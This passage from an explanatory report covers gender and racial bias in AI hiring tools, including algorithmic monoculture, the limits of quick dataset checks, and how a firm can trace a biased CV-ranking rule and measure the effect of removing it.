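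A simulation better shows what applicants could do about rejection by every model. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants and got results for 939. Everyone received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But when the researchers limited each person to a plausible range of jobs, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection by every model below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

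Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture raises the risk of being shut out everywhere. The simple hiring model in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) gives one reason for caution. In that model, firms take turns hiring their favourite remaining candidate, so sharing a ranking can change who is left out, though not how many. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) focuses more on who is left out, and describes a shared screening system as a bottleneck that can close many paths for the same person.

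The evidence on women has two important gaps: pymetrics scored games rather than CVs, and Bommasani and colleagues analysed unequal selection by race but not by gender. A comparison by gender would cover only about half of the applicants, since about 28% reported being male and 19% female, and gender was missing for 52%.

Shared software is only one possible cause of repeated rejection. If employers with unrelated tools also reject women with career breaks, switching suppliers will not help those women. A regulator could check for this by comparing the same applicants' results at employers that use different suppliers.

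### When a dataset check is enough

A quick check can reveal a fault but can rarely rule one out. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes a recruiting tool at Amazon that learned to penalise CVs containing the word "women's". Comparing the past success of CVs with and without that word could have revealed the pattern in an afternoon. A developer who finds such a pattern has reason to hold back the tool without waiting for a large audit.

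Simple counts are also enough when the problem is absence. If a speech collection contains almost no women, its creators can record more of them before anyone trains a model. If a job advertisement uses "salesman", the employer can replace the word without knowing how many women it would have put off.

Other cheap checks can give false reassurance:

- A tool may receive CVs without names but infer gender from their language. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* describes evidence that employers do the same.
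- A tool may treat men's and women's names alike and still penalise pregnancy. One of the two audits of the same ChatGPT version found exactly this.
- A tool may show little bias on stated gender but a significant one on educational background, as recent models did in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025). If women and men attended different colleges, this could affect them differently.
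- A dataset may include enough women but record good female employees as poor ones. In Ceccon and colleagues' experiments with income records, wrong labels like these did more damage than leaving out most of the women.
- An overall selection rate may hide unequal treatment in particular jobs. Across all pymetrics positions, Black applicants' rate was 90% of White applicants', above the four-fifths threshold. Yet 10.6% of the positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants.

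The same averaging could hide gender bias. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a supplier could recommend only men as doctors and only women as nurses and still recommend men and women at equal rates overall.

### From a suspected harm to a remedy

An investigation can first name the harm, then trace it back to the level where someone can act, and check the outcome after the change. For the engineering firm, the harm is lost interviews. Seven of its 100 female applicants reach the top 40, but ten would if women and men were selected at equal rates.

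The developer can trace the cause by rerunning the tool on the same 400 CVs and changing one thing at a time. Suppose removing names and other obvious signs of gender still leaves seven women in the top 40, but removing the deduction for career gaps raises the number to nine. The firm's own rule then accounts for two of the three missing places, and chance or women's shorter work experience could account for the third.

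The firm can stop there because it has found something it can change. It can drop the deduction without explaining why women take more career breaks. But it should record that work experience may still put women at a disadvantage, because critics of bias measurement fear that this larger problem will be overlooked.

Sometimes only the supplier can act, because a client cannot retrain a model it rents. American courts are considering how far suppliers are responsible. Gao and colleagues report that a federal judge ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells screening software to many large companies, must face a class action alleging discrimination against women, Black applicants and older workers.

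Researchers could do more to help the people who have to act on their research. Only 20 of the 189 papers Ghosh and Wilson reviewed (10.6%) recommended ways to apply their findings in real systems.

After dropping the deduction, the firm should compare interviews and job offers as well as rankings, since recruiters may still reject the additional women. This is difficult with few applicants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 7% to 9% in the share of women who reach the top 40, the firm would need about 2,900 female applicants before the change and as many after it, or 29 rounds on each side at 100 per round. Rerunning old CVs is therefore the better way to measure a small improvement, though live results can reveal a large reversal like the one in Amsterdam.
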